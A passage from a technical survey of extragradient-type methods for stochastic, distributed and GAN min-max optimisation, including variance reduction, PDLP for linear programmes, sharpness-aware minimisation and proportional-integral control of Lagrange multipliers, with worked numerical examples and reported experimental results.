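The last term supplies extragradient's inward pull. With independent samples, its average is the square of the average matrix, which for xy is −1 times the identity. With a shared sample, it is the average of M². For the first pair, that average is −5 times the identity, which gives a stronger pull. For the second, it is +3 times the identity, which pushes outwards because squaring removes the sign of the curvature.

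Mishchenko, Kovalev and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient*, had proposed the shared sample because extragradient works by approximating the proximal point step. With one sample, the distance between the end points of the extragradient step and that sample's proximal step is at most η²L² times the length of the proximal step. With two different samples, extragradient does not approximate the proximal step of any game. Their theorems assume that every sample's operator is monotone, which is false for the second pair. In their test on random 200-dimensional bilinear games, every method except the shared-sample one diverged when the samples' gradients differed at the solution. When the gradients were the same there, the shared-sample method converged linearly.

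Mishchenko and colleagues also prove a rate of order 1/√t for the average trial point, but Yoon and Loizou object that the theorem bounds the gap of the expected average, the point one would get by averaging over many separate runs. If the solution is (0, 0), a useless algorithm that outputs (k, k) or (−k, −k) with equal probability has zero gap by this measure, since its expected output is always (0, 0). On bounded sets, the expected gap also falls as 1/√t for both kinds of sampling. For bilinear games, *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* (2021) gives a rate of order 1/√K for shared-sample extragradient with averaging, where K is the number of samples.

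The expected distance can also grow while typical runs converge. With independent samples at η = 0.1, the second pair's expected squared distance grows by 3.25 per cent per step, yet a typical run halves its distance every 26 steps. The expectation grows because a few runs with long unlucky streaks dominate it. Yoon and Loizou point out that several earlier papers had shown only that the expected distance rises, which does not prove that a method diverges.

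Their other results give conditions for each scheme. Shared sampling needs every sample's operator to have a bounded Lipschitz constant; otherwise it can converge to a wrong point, even on a bounded set with bounded variance. On unbounded sets, equal steps proportional to k^(−α), with α between ½ and 1, give the average trial point a gap of order T^(−(1−α)) with high probability. The high-probability qualification is necessary because, on the second pair, each run ends up circling the solution at its own random distance, which can be arbitrarily large.

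### Explore far, update cautiously

The formula for xy suggests making the trial step γ longer than the update step η. To leading order the pull is 2ηγ − η² and the noise is η²σ², so a longer trial step strengthens the pull without adding much noise. *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) bases its double step size on this idea. With γ = η = 0.5, the expected squared distance settles at 1.67σ², and cutting η to 0.05 while keeping γ = 0.5 lowers it to 0.067σ².

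To reach the solution exactly, the steps must shrink at different speeds. The method converges with probability one, in its last iterate, for every unconstrained monotone Lipschitz problem with independent samples, provided the steps are small enough and

Σηγ = ∞, Ση² < ∞ and Σηγ² < ∞.

The first condition keeps the total pull toward a solution unlimited. The second limits the noise from the real step, and the third limits the error that a noisy trial point causes when F is not affine. Trial steps proportional to k^(−0.2) and real steps proportional to k^(−0.7) satisfy all three. For affine operators, the trial step can stay constant, and the squared residual can then fall as fast as 1/k. For general monotone operators, the theorem gives no rate.

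Like ordinary extragradient, the method needs two gradients per step and one extra vector in memory. The samples for the two gradients must also be independent. Yoon and Loizou prove that if the gradients share a sample, both the iterates and their weighted average can diverge with probability one, even with these step sizes. In the second pair above, a longer trial step only strengthens the outward push.

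### Growing batches, variance reduction and reshuffling

A method can also reduce the noise itself by using larger batches as the run goes on, since averaging m samples divides the variance by m. Lee and Kim's fast extragradient method keeps its last-iterate guarantee if the variance at step k falls in proportion to 1/k. Sohrabi and colleagues note that under constant noise, the error term in its bound grows in proportion to k. If one sample has variance 1 and the variance at step k must be 1/k, step 1,000 needs 1,000 samples for each of its two gradients, and the first 1,000 steps use about a million in total. On a finite dataset, the batch eventually becomes the whole dataset.

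Variance reduction keeps the batch small by storing a reference. The method occasionally computes the full gradient F(v) at a point v and keeps both. At later points it draws a sample i and uses

F_i(z) − F_i(v) + F(v).

This estimate is right on average, and its error shrinks as z approaches v. Suppose two samples have gradients 5 and 1 at v, so the stored average is 3, and gradients 5.2 and 1.1 at z, where the true average is 3.15. The corrected estimates at z are 3.2 and 3.1, much closer to the true average than the raw gradients are. The method has to store two more vectors, compute a second gradient per sample and periodically pass over all the data.

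For strongly convex-concave games with n samples and condition number κ = L/μ, Mishchenko and colleagues report that a variance-reduced extragradient method needs on the order of n + κ sample gradients to reduce the error by a constant factor. Full-batch extragradient needs about nκ. With a million samples and κ = 1,000, the variance-reduced method needs roughly one pass over the data instead of a thousand.

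For merely monotone games, Sohrabi and colleagues compare two methods that combine variance reduction with anchoring. E-Halpern guarantees an expected residual of order k^(−1/3) for its last iterate, but requires the sampled operators to be Lipschitz on average. RAIN++ uses several phases with restarts to reach about k^(−1/2), the best possible order up to logarithmic factors, but its guarantee is for a point drawn at random from the run. Sohrabi and colleagues also cite reports that variance reduction brings little practical benefit for deep networks.

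Random reshuffling adds almost no computation. It puts the n samples in a random order, takes one full extragradient step with each, then reshuffles. Over a pass, the errors of the individual samples largely cancel, and for small steps the pass approximates one extragradient step with the exact operator. *Stochastic Extragradient with Random Reshuffling* (Emmanouilidis, Vidal and Loizou, 2024) proves that, for strongly monotone and affine problems, the last iterate's expected squared distance from the solution after K passes is of order 1/(nK²), up to logarithms. Drawing samples with replacement gives 1/(nK), so at K = 100 the reshuffling rate is a hundred times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms.

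However, their theorem for strongly monotone problems allows only very small steps. With n = 1,000, L = 1 for every sample and μ = 0.1, the largest permitted real step is about 0.000003. At that step, the squared-distance term in the bound takes about 8,800 passes to halve. This step limit probably comes from the proof, and their experiments show the faster behaviour without such long runs. For problems that are only monotone, they bound just a weighted average of the squared residuals at the start of each pass. That bound is of order 1/√(nK) and does not require large batches. The method stores one extra integer per sample.

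### Anchoring with one noisy gradient per step

Sohrabi and colleagues ask whether a last-iterate rate is possible with a single sample per step, constant noise and none of these devices. Their answer, published in 2026, is a stripped-down version of their anchored method, GOMA, that has no gradient-based trial step at all:

w = βz₀ + (1 − β)z,

z⁺ = w − η × (noisy gradient at w),

with β = 1/(k + 2) and η = 1/(L√κ (k + 2)^(3/4)). Here κ ≥ 1 comes from their noise assumption, which allows the expected squared length of a noisy gradient to be as large as σ² + κ‖F(w)‖². The noise may therefore grow without limit far from the solution.

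The proof imagines a second run from the same start with the same steps but exact gradients. Call its points z̄. By the Lipschitz bound,

‖F(z)‖² ≤ 2‖F(z̄)‖² + 2L²‖z − z̄‖².

The first term concerns a method without noise. Sohrabi and colleagues bound it by tracking a decreasing quantity, as in other anchored methods. They find that ‖F(z̄)‖² is at most 33L²κD²/√(N + 1) after N steps, where D is the distance from the starting point to a solution.

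The second term measures how far the noise has driven the real run from the reference run. Both runs feel the same pull towards z₀, which multiplies the difference between them by 1 − β at every step. Monotonicity ensures that the gradient step does not systematically drive them apart. The expected squared difference E therefore behaves roughly as

next E = (1 − 2/k)E + C/k^(3/2),

where the last term is the new noise, of order η². The solution shrinks as 1/√k. One complication is that the noise depends on the residual at w, so the proof also needs a bound on the reference run's residual at every point where it evaluates a gradient. Sohrabi and colleagues credit ChatGPT with finding a sign error that invalidated an earlier version of the analysis, and with proposing the reference run as the repair.

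Adding the two parts gives

expected ‖F(z_N)‖² ≤ (1570L²κD² + 8σ²/κ) / √(N + 1).

The squared residual thus falls at a rate of 1/√N and the residual at 1/N^(1/4), so making the residual ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many samples. The lower bound for the squared residual is of order 1/N up to logarithms, and at that rate the same improvement would take only 100 times as many. RAIN++ attains that order with variance reduction, and Sohrabi and colleagues leave open whether a method can do so without variance reduction or growing batches. When there is no noise, the simplified method's squared residual falls only as 1/k, compared with 1/k² for the full GOMA.

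The method was tested on xy, starting from (1, 1), with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to each gradient entry. After 1,000 gradient calls, its residual was nearly ten times smaller than any competitor's. E-Halpern levelled off around 0.1, RAIN++ oscillated, and the double step method and fast extragradient made little progress.

This result does not follow from the theorem. For this game, the theorem's bound on the squared residual is 99 after 1,000 steps and falls below the starting value of 2 only after about 2.5 million steps. The ranking also depends on tuning. By the formula for xy, a double step method with γ = 0.5 and η = 2/(k + 20) has an expected squared residual of about 0.008 after 500 steps (1,000 gradients). Stochastic GOMA, with the step sizes from its theorem, reaches about 0.07.

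Those double steps rely on knowing how strongly the players are coupled. A second test used an average of ten bilinear games, where each sample coupled only one pair of variables, with strength between 0.1 and 1. Averaging makes the couplings ten times weaker, and the double step's pull toward the equilibrium falls with the square of the coupling. The double step method stalled at around 0.1, E-Halpern and fast extragradient diverged, and GOMA and RAIN++ converged.

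### Payoff perturbation under noise

For games over bounded strategy sets, GABP (Abe and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to each player's payoff for moving away from an anchor strategy. The penalty provides curvature, which lets small steps average out the noise. A fixed anchor would shift the equilibrium, so the method periodically moves the anchor to a more recent strategy. It uses one gradient per step and stores the anchor. Its last iterate has an expected gap of about T^(−1/7) with noisy gradients and 1/T with exact ones, up to logarithms. With noise, making the gap ten times smaller therefore takes about ten million times as many rounds. Sohrabi and colleagues' rate is faster, but it is for the residual on unbounded problems, so the two are not directly comparable.

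| Method | Gradients per step | Extra vectors stored | Guarantee under noise | Iterate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extragradient, equal steps, bounded set | 2 | Trial point, running average | Gap 1/√T | Average |
| Double step size | 2 | Trial point | Converges; squared residual up to 1/T if affine | Last |
| Fast extragradient, growing batches | 2 growing batches | Trial point, start | Residual 1/T, counting steps and not samples | Last |
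| E-Halpern | 1, plus periodic large batches | Start, reference gradient | Residual T^(−1/3) | Last |
| RAIN++ | 2, plus periodic large batches | Start, reference gradient | Residual about T^(−1/2) | Random |
| Reshuffling, strongly monotone | 2 | Trial point | Squared distance 1/(nK²) | Last |
| Stochastic GOMA | 1 | Start | Residual T^(−1/4) | Last |
| GABP, bounded set | 1 | Anchor | Gap T^(−1/7) | Last |

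### Step sizes without knowing L

All these step sizes depend on L, which is rarely known for a large model and may not exist. Yoon, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Polyak-Type Extragradient Methods for Monotone Root-Finding Problems*, choose the real step from quantities the method has already computed. For a monotone F, every solution lies on one side of the plane through w at right angles to F(w). If the trial step is short enough, z lies on the other side. The real step moves z to the nearest point of the plane:

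η = F(w)·(z − w) / ‖F(w)‖².

Boris Polyak's rule for minimisation also chooses the step that minimises an upper bound on the distance from the next point to a solution. On xy, starting from (1, 1) with γ = 0.5, the trial point is (0.5, 1.5), η is 0.4 and the new point is (0.4, 1.2), which is exactly where the proximal point step lands.

Khobotov's line search sets the trial step by shortening γ until F changes little between z and w. Each step needs two gradient evaluations, plus one for each rejected attempt, and storage for one extra vector. The squared distance to a solution falls at every step, and summing these decreases shows that the smallest squared residual over K steps is of order 1/K.

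With sampled operators, the same rule keeps this rate if they all share a solution. Otherwise it may fail to converge, because the steps never shrink and differences between the samples keep moving the iterates. For this case, Yoon and colleagues use decreasing steps and prove an expected squared residual of order 1/√K, provided the iterates stay bounded. They can guarantee this only under extra assumptions, such as strongly monotone samples.

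*Single-call Polyak-Type Extragradient Methods for Monotone Root-Finding Problems* (Li, 2026) applies this rule to the optimistic method, using one new gradient per step and storing one more vector. The best iterate keeps the 1/K rate. The proof covers constant trial steps only up to about 0.1/L, compared with nearly 1/L for the two-gradient version, though Li warns that this limit may be conservative.

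Some operators have no Lipschitz constant. The slope of F(x) = x³ is 3x², which grows without limit, but it never exceeds 4 + |F(x)|. An operator is (L₀, L₁)-Lipschitz when its rate of change is at most L₀ + L₁‖F‖ in this way. Greenberg and Loizou (2026), in *Extragradient and Past Extragradient Methods for (L₀, L₁)-Lipschitz Variational Inequalities*, use extragradient steps of size

ν / (L₀ + L₁‖F(z)‖),

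with ν below about 0.57 in the monotone case. Where the gradient is large the step has nearly constant length, much like gradient clipping in neural-network training.

The paper proves a gap of order 1/K for extragradient, and for the optimistic method with a more complicated step size. Both bounds hold for the average of the trial points and allow constraints. A line search can be used when L₀ and L₁ are unknown. The constant in the bounds can be very large, because the proof allows for the steepest region the run might cross. With L₀ = L₁ = 1, a starting distance of 5 and F = 0 at the solution, the constant is about 740 times larger than for an ordinary Lipschitz operator with L = 1. The paper leaves last-iterate rates for these operators to future work.

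### Many machines

When the data sit on several machines, each machine m has its own operator F_m, and F is their average. In the simplest distributed extragradient method, every machine sends its gradient at z, then its gradient at w. This behaves exactly like extragradient on one computer, but each step needs two rounds of communication, which can take far longer than computing the gradients.

Machines can communicate less often by each taking several extragradient steps on its own operator before they average their points. If their data differ, these local steps change where the method ends up. Suppose one machine has the objective (x − 1)y and the other has 3(x + 1)y. Their average is 2xy + y, whose solution is (−0.5, 0). With step size η = 0.1 and an average after every step, the method settles 0.07 away from the solution, because even a single trial step uses only local data. With ten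 local steps per round, it settles 0.54 away. Cutting η to 0.01 with ten local steps reduces the distance to 0.04, but each round then makes much less progress.

The stored reference from variance reduction removes this drift. The machines together compute F(v) at a common point v, and each then uses F_m(z) − F_m(v) + F(v) for its local steps. If v and every machine's iterate are at the true solution, this estimate is zero, so the method stays there. Each machine must store v, F_m(v) and F(v).

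Machines can compress their messages by sending, for example, a random one per cent of the gradient's entries, each multiplied by 100 so that the message is correct on average. The expected squared error is then 99 times the squared length of the gradient, which stays large near the solution if the machines' gradients cancel only when averaged. Each machine can instead compress the difference F_m(z) − F_m(v) between its gradients at the current point z and a reference point v. The error then shrinks as z and v approach the solution, and the last iterate still converges linearly on strongly monotone problems, but each machine must store a reference.

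Local computation can reduce communication only so far. If the machines' operators can differ arbitrarily, any method that combines gradients needs on the order of (L/μ) log(1/ε) rounds for accuracy ε in the worst case, the same as plain distributed extragradient. Fewer rounds are enough when the data are similar, so that each difference F − F_m has a Lipschitz constant δ much smaller than L. One machine can then solve implicit steps on its own operator without communication and use the network only for the difference, which allows steps of order 1/δ. The last iterate reaches accuracy ε in on the order of (δ/μ) log(1/ε) rounds. With L = 1, δ = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, the factor multiplying log(1/ε) falls from 1,000 to 20.

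### Linear programmes on GPUs

Linear programmes, Korpelevich's original application, are now among the largest saddle-point problems being solved. The programme of minimising c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0 has the Lagrange function c·x + y·(b − Ax). The standard alternative to first-order methods is an interior-point solver, which factorises a matrix built from A at every step. The factors can need far more memory than A, and the factorisation is hard to split among a GPU's many cores. First-order methods only multiply by A and its transpose. A matrix with a billion non-zero entries takes about 12 gigabytes to store, or 24 with a second copy arranged for the transpose.

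The leading first-order method here is the primal-dual method of Antonin Chambolle and Thomas Pock. One step is

x⁺ = P(x − τ(c − Aᵀy)),

y⁺ = P(y + σ(b − A(2x⁺ − x))),

where P replaces negative entries with zero and τ and σ are now the two step sizes. The first player takes a plain gradient step. The second responds to a point beyond x⁺, as if the first player were going to repeat its last move. Hsieh and colleagues describe the method as a one-sided, alternating relative of the reflected gradient method, which computes its trial point as 2z − (previous z) and so stores an old point where Popov's method stores an old gradient.

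Each step of the primal-dual method takes one multiplication by A and one by its transpose, half as many as extragradient. On xy with both step sizes equal to η, the distance to the equilibrium is multiplied in the long run by √(1 − η²) per step, which is 0.866 at η = 0.5, compared with 0.901 for extragradient. If the singular values of A lie between 0.1 and 1, the primal-dual method with steps of 1 takes 138 steps, or 138 gradients, to halve the part of the error that shrinks most slowly, while extragradient takes 282 gradients. In the earlier supplier problem, from the same start and with steps of 0.5, the primal-dual method reduces the expensive supplier's amount to zero in four steps instead of five.

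Both methods remain slow in directions where A is weak. The iterates take many steps to circle the equilibrium there, and restarting from their average speeds up convergence. With a coupling of 0.1 and a step size of 1, one turn takes about 63 steps. The last iterate is then still at 73 per cent of its starting distance from the equilibrium, but the average over the turn is at about 4 per cent. Restarting from the average repeats this gain, while the last iterate without restarts needs more than 600 steps to reach 4 per cent. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* applies the same combination of averaging and scheduled restarts to noisy extragradient.

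PDLP, a solver that David Applegate and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines the primal-dual method with restarts, adaptive step sizes and rescaling of the matrix. They compared it with SCS, another first-order solver, on 383 problems with a limit of one hour each. At a relative accuracy of 10⁻⁸, PDLP left 49 problems unsolved and SCS left 227, and PDLP's geometric mean solving time was 6.3 times shorter. This comparison does not measure the gain over extragradient.

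GPU versions of PDLP do the same multiplications in parallel. PDLP needs a running average as well as the current and previous points, and its restarts depend on that average. Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang later replaced the averaging with anchoring to the latest restart point, so that the guarantee applies to the last iterate. Averaging is harmless in a linear programme, since the variables are quantities and prices and an average of feasible points still satisfies every constraint. Extragradient is more general because it needs no separate formula for each player and also applies when the players' losses are not linear.

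## Adversarial and constrained training of neural networks

The theorems for monotone games do not cover neural-network losses, so the case for training networks with extragradient rests mainly on experiments, most of them with GANs. Training classifiers to withstand tampered inputs and training networks under constraints also lead to min-max problems.

### The GAN game

The discriminator D gives each image x a probability D(x) of being real, and the generator G turns random numbers z into an image G(z). In the original version the discriminator maximises, and the generator minimises,

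(average of log D(x) over real images) + (average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z).

In practice the generator usually minimises −log D(G(z)) instead, which gives it stronger gradients early in training. This makes the game non-zero-sum but leaves its stationary points unchanged.

The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) replaces the discriminator's probability with a score that may not change faster than its input. The discriminator is trained to give real images a higher average score than generated ones. To limit the score's slope, one can clip the discriminator's weights to a fixed range or add a gradient penalty, a loss term that increases as the slope moves away from 1.

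*Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) uses a tiny WGAN to show how such a game cycles. The real data are normally distributed with unknown mean v, the generator adds a number θ to random noise, and the discriminator gives x the score wx. The payoff is then w(v − θ), which is the xy game with v − θ as the first player's variable. In the paper's simulations, gradient steps circled the correct mean. Momentum, gradient penalties and extra discriminator steps made the circles smaller but did not stop the cycling, while the optimistic method's last iterate converged. The gradient penalty cannot solve the problem in this example because the score is flat at equilibrium (w = 0), and the penalty pushes its slope towards 1.

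### Combining the methods with Adam

Most GANs train with Adam, which keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

Adam divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ at update t, to correct for starting both at zero. It then moves the weight by −ηd, where d is the corrected m over the square root of the corrected v. Optimistic Adam, which Daskalakis and colleagues introduced, uses

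new θ = θ − 2ηd + η(previous d).

Extra-Adam, from Gidel and colleagues, first takes a trial step −ηd, where η is the step size and d is Adam's update direction. It computes the gradient at the trial point and uses it to update Adam's running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. It then recomputes d from these averages and uses it to take the actual step from the original point.

On xy, with η = 0.5 and the common values β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.9, Extra-Adam's first trial step goes from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), as in plain extragradient. The real step then ends at (0.48, 1.43), which is 1.51 from the solution, up from 1.41 at the start. Plain extragradient ends 1.27 away. Momentum accounts for part of the difference, since Extra-Adam with β₁ = 0 ends 1.39 away.

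The main inequality in Korpelevich's proof, which shows that the distance to a solution never increases, fails for Extra-Adam. The proof requires the trial and real steps to use the same step size, below 1/L. Adam gives each weight its own step size, which the new gradient changes between the two steps. If the rescaling were fixed, the proof could measure distance in rescaled units, but Adam's rescaling keeps changing. Adam also divides by the size of the gradient, which keeps the steps about η long even when the gradient is small, so the effective step size can exceed 1/L near a solution. Gidel and colleagues give no convergence proof for Extra-Adam.

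### Early GAN experiments

The true distribution of images is unknown, so researchers compare GANs using two scores based on a pretrained image classifier. The inception score is high when the classifier is confident about each generated image and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the classifier's internal features on real and generated images, and a lower FID is better.

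Daskalakis and colleagues first trained convolutional WGANs on 40,000 six-letter DNA sequences drawn from a distribution they had chosen, so they could measure how close each model came to it. They did 50 runs for each optimiser and learning rate. When they picked models by discriminator loss on held-out data, the optimistic method came closer to the true distribution than the gradient-descent variants. When they used the weights from the last epoch, optimistic Adam came closest. The optimistic method worked better with one discriminator step per generator step than with five. This fits the theory, because the generator's saved gradient predicts its next one less well after five discriminator steps.

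"Training GANs with Optimism" also compares Optimistic Adam with Adam for training a WGAN with a gradient penalty on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Optimistic Adam with one discriminator step per generator step had a higher inception score than Adam with either one or five. It used two gradients per generator update, counting both networks, while Adam with five discriminator steps used six. The settings came from earlier work with Adam, so they did not favour Optimistic Adam. The paper repeats the comparison of the two best methods over 35 runs.

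Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues (2018) tested full extragradient steps in *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems*. On a grid of 16 Gaussian clusters, generators trained with Adam or RMSprop (a similar adaptive method) missed clusters or jumped between them, and the extra step greatly reduced this. On CIFAR-10, a WGAN's inception score and FID, averaged over eight seeds, were better with the extra step after a warm-up period. The reported comparison does not adjust for the second gradient computed in each extragradient step.

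"Optimistic Mirror Descent in Saddle-Point Problems: Going the Extra (Gradient) Mile" proves that the last iterate converges in "coherent" problems, where the saddle points are exactly the points that satisfy the Minty condition. With noisy gradients, the proof requires the condition to hold with strict inequality away from the saddle points, which excludes f(x, y) = xy. Nobody has shown that GAN losses are coherent.

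### Separating the update from the averaging

Gidel and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, with five seeds and 500,000 generator updates per run, and searched over Adam's settings for every method. The table gives the FID of a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 as a WGAN with a gradient penalty. "Recent average" is an exponential moving average that covers roughly the last 10,000 updates.

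| Method | Gradients per generator update (discriminator + generator) | No averaging | Average of the whole run | Recent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, simultaneous | 1 + 1 | 23.74 ± 2.79 | 26.29 ± 5.56 | 21.89 ± 2.51 |
| Adam, five discriminator steps | 5 + 1 | 21.65 ± 0.66 | 19.91 ± 0.43 | 20.69 ± 0.37 |
| Extra-Adam | 2 + 2 | 19.42 ± 0.15 | 18.13 ± 0.51 | 16.78 ± 0.21 |
| Extra-Adam with a stored gradient | 1 + 1 | 19.95 ± 0.38 | 22.45 ± 0.93 | 17.85 ± 0.40 |
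| Optimistic Adam | 1 + 1 | 18.88 ± 0.55 | 21.23 ± 1.19 | 16.91 ± 0.32 |

Switching from Adam with five discriminator steps and no averaging to Extra-Adam with the recent average improves FID by 4.9 points. The update accounts for 2.2 points of this if we change it first and 3.9 if we add averaging first. Averaging accounts for 2.6 and 1.0 points respectively. The update's share of the improvement is therefore between about half and four fifths.

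The runs had equal numbers of generator updates, which favours methods that use more gradients per update. Even so, optimistic Adam matched Extra-Adam with half as many gradients, both with and without the recent average. On this network, the gain came from correcting the gradient, and computing a second gradient for each update added nothing measurable.

The result did not hold for every network. On a smaller convolutional network with weight clipping, the inception score was 6.05 ± 0.12 with simultaneous Adam, 6.38 ± 0.09 with Extra-Adam and 5.74 ± 0.10 with optimistic Adam. With a gradient penalty, the same network scored 6.25 with Adam using five discriminator steps and 6.22 with Extra-Adam, though Extra-Adam trained faster in wall-clock time. Extra-Adam was also less sensitive to the learning rate.

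Averaging the iterates over the whole run can improve the inception score but worsen FID. For the version with a stored gradient, averaging raised the residual network's inception score from 7.84 to 8.01, but it also raised FID from 19.95 to 22.45. Gidel and colleagues attribute this to blurrier images, which FID penalises more heavily.

### Noise, lookahead and later practice

*Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (Chavdarova, Fleuret and colleagues, 2019) cites a result in which a batch eight times larger improved a GAN's inception score on ImageNet by 46 per cent. It also constructs a game that extragradient solves with exact gradients but not with sampled ones. In its simplest form, the game consists of two separate xy games, and each gradient sample covers only one of them. If the trial step and the real step use independent samples, they move different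 pairs of variables half the time. The real step is then a plain gradient step, which multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium of the pair it moves by 1 + η², where η is the step size. When both steps move the same pair, the factor is 1 − η² + η⁴. The product of the two factors is 1 + η⁶, so over a long run the distance grows whatever the step size.

The proposed remedy is variance reduction, which requires about five sample gradients per player per step: two for the trial step, two for the real step and, on average, one for the occasional full pass over the data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method performed about as well as full-batch extragradient with less computation. On other standard datasets, it made training more stable and could improve strong models late in training.

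Lookahead needs no extra gradients. *Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax* (Chavdarova, Pagliardini and colleagues, 2020) applied it to GANs. Lookahead pulls both networks back towards earlier weights and continues training from there, whereas ordinary weight averaging does not affect training. Adding lookahead to Adam or extragradient improved results on four image datasets. Its best FID on CIFAR-10 was 12.19 without class labels, better than the published result of BigGAN, which uses labels, 30 times as many parameters and 16 times larger batches. The two results come from different networks and codebases, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the optimiser. FID improved sharply right after each pull-back, as one would expect if the networks were rotating, although averaging away noise could produce a similar improvement.

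Stable training does not guarantee an equilibrium either. Chavdarova and colleagues cite experiments in which GANs often settled at stationary points that attract nearby runs but are not local equilibria.

These experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and mostly use 32-by-32-pixel images, so it is unclear from them how much extragradient would improve larger models. Averaging recent weights requires only one more copy of each network, and it lowered FID by one to three points in the table. Gidel and colleagues also found it quite important to give the two networks different learning rates. In theory, this is equivalent to rescaling the losses, and on the objective xy it only changes the circular path into an ellipse.

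Adversarial losses are now also used to distill diffusion models, which need many steps to produce an image, into generators that need only a few. The generator also learns to copy the diffusion model, through a loss term that does not depend on the discriminator. If this term is curved near the solution, it damps the rotation, as the first player's ½x² term does in the game ½x² + xy.

### Classifiers trained against tampered inputs

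An image classifier can fail when someone changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Adversarial training minimises, over the weights θ, the average over training examples of

the maximum over δ of loss(θ, x + δ), where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size.

For a linear classifier, the maximum has an exact formula. If the label c is 1 or −1 and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x, the worst δ has entries −cε sign(wᵢ) and lowers the margin c w·x by ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|. With a thousand weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.03, the margin falls by 0.3. Substituting this formula for the maximum leaves an ordinary minimisation problem, which is convex for the usual losses.

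Deep networks have no such formula. The standard approach is to take several projected gradient-ascent steps on the input, then update the weights using the resulting perturbation. With ten ascent steps, each weight update takes about eleven gradient computations. But the perturbation is computed from scratch for each update, so the players have little chance to cycle.

Consider a game in which the first player chooses x to minimise xy and the second chooses y in [−1, 1] to maximise it. If the second player solves its problem fully each time, the first player is minimising |x|, and with steps of 0.1 it ends up within 0.1 of zero. The second player keeps jumping between −1 and 1, but this does no harm because only the first player's result matters, just as only the classifier's weights matter in adversarial training. Extragradient becomes more relevant if one saves computation by keeping each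 perturbation and updating it only once per weight update, since that is plain gradient descent-ascent.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) uses the same structure, but perturbs the weights. It looks for weights whose loss stays low after any change of length up to ρ, because such flat regions are thought to generalise better. SAM computes the gradient g at the weights w, then computes a second gradient at w + ρg/‖g‖ and uses it to step from w. Its trial step goes uphill, unlike the downhill trial step of extragradient.

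Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Extragradient for Effective Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Deep Learning*, add a downhill step first. Their method, EISAM, is

y = w − sg,

w⁺ = y − η(gradient at y + ρg/‖g‖).

EISAM is not the extragradient method, because its real step starts from y, not w. Substituting the first line into the second shows that the second gradient is taken at w + (ρ − s‖g‖)g/‖g‖. EISAM is therefore SAM with a slightly smaller radius, plus a plain gradient step of size s. With ‖g‖ = 1, ρ = 0.1 and s = 0.001, the radius shrinks by one per cent. There is also no persistent second player, so extragradient theory gives no reason to expect a gain.

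The measured gains over SAM are small. Each figure in the table is an average over three seeds.

| Test accuracy, per cent | SGD | SAM | EISAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.41 ± 0.07 | 96.76 ± 0.09 | 96.84 ± 0.09 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 83.31 ± 0.41 | 85.23 ± 0.01 | 85.85 ± 0.11 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.09 ± 0.12 | 77.81 ± 0.04 | 78.01 ± 0.07 |

SAM and EISAM both compute two gradients per step, while SGD computes one, so the comparison between SAM and EISAM uses equal numbers of gradient calls. On the CIFAR datasets, however, Fu and colleagues tried two values of s for every combination of the other settings, so EISAM's best result was chosen from twice as many configurations as SAM's. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, EISAM scored 78.64 ± 0.81 per cent and SAM 76.02 ± 0.80, but three existing SAM variants scored between 78.19 and 78.41. The curvature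 measurements were also mixed. On the training data, the lowest recorded value of the largest curvature was 50 for SAM and 77 for EISAM, but on the test data EISAM's was lower.

### Constraints and proportional-integral control

Someone training a network may want to minimise its loss subject to a limit, for example on its size or how often it makes a certain kind of error. Let e be the amount by which the network exceeds the limit. The Lagrange function adds λe to the loss, where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the penalty per unit of excess. The weights take gradient descent steps and the multiplier increases by ηe at each step, so the weights and multiplier can oscillate like the buyer and the price in Korpelevich's linear programmes.

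Engineers call this rule integral control, because λ is η times the sum of past violations. Proportional-integral (PI) control also responds to the current violation:

λ_{k+1} = λ₀ + γe_k + η(e₀ + … + e_k).

Subtracting the same formula for λ_k gives

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + ηe_k + γ(e_k − e_{k−1}).

The generalised optimistic method is Popov's method with a trial step γ and a real step η of different sizes. Applied to the multiplier, with μ as the stored point, it is

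λ_k = μ_k + γe_{k−1}, μ_{k+1} = μ_k + ηe_k.

Eliminating μ gives the same formula, with the trial step as the proportional gain and the real step as the integral gain. Sohrabi and colleagues credit this equivalence to a 2024 paper by Sohrabi and other coauthors. They report that this paper and a 2020 paper by Adam Stooke and colleagues showed that PI control is effective for Lagrange multipliers.

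The xy game shows the effect again when it is written as the constraint x = 0 with multiplier λ and no other loss. If the weight x takes steps of 0.5 and η = 0.1, integral control alone makes the distance from the solution grow by 2.5 per cent per step. Adding γ = 0.5 makes it shrink by 14 per cent per step in the long run. Because the weight has just moved by −0.5λ, the term γ(e_k − e_{k−1}) damps the multiplier. This damping is too weak if the integral gain is too large. With η = 0.5 and the same γ, the distance grows by 4.7 per cent per step.

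PI control adds almost no computation to neural network training. Training already computes the constraint violations, so the method only has to store one extra number per constraint. It needs no second gradient for the weights and leaves their optimiser unchanged. However, the multiplier λ can be slow to respond after it reaches zero. Suppose a constraint holds with 0.1 to spare for 1,000 steps, and the program keeps adding up the violations. With η = 0.1, the integral part falls to −10. If the constraint then fails by 0.1, the multiplier stays at zero for almost another 1,000 steps. The same delay makes optimistic multiplicative weights slow. Storing the multiplier itself and resetting it to zero whenever it would become negative avoids the problem.

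## Self-play in multi-agent reinforcement learning

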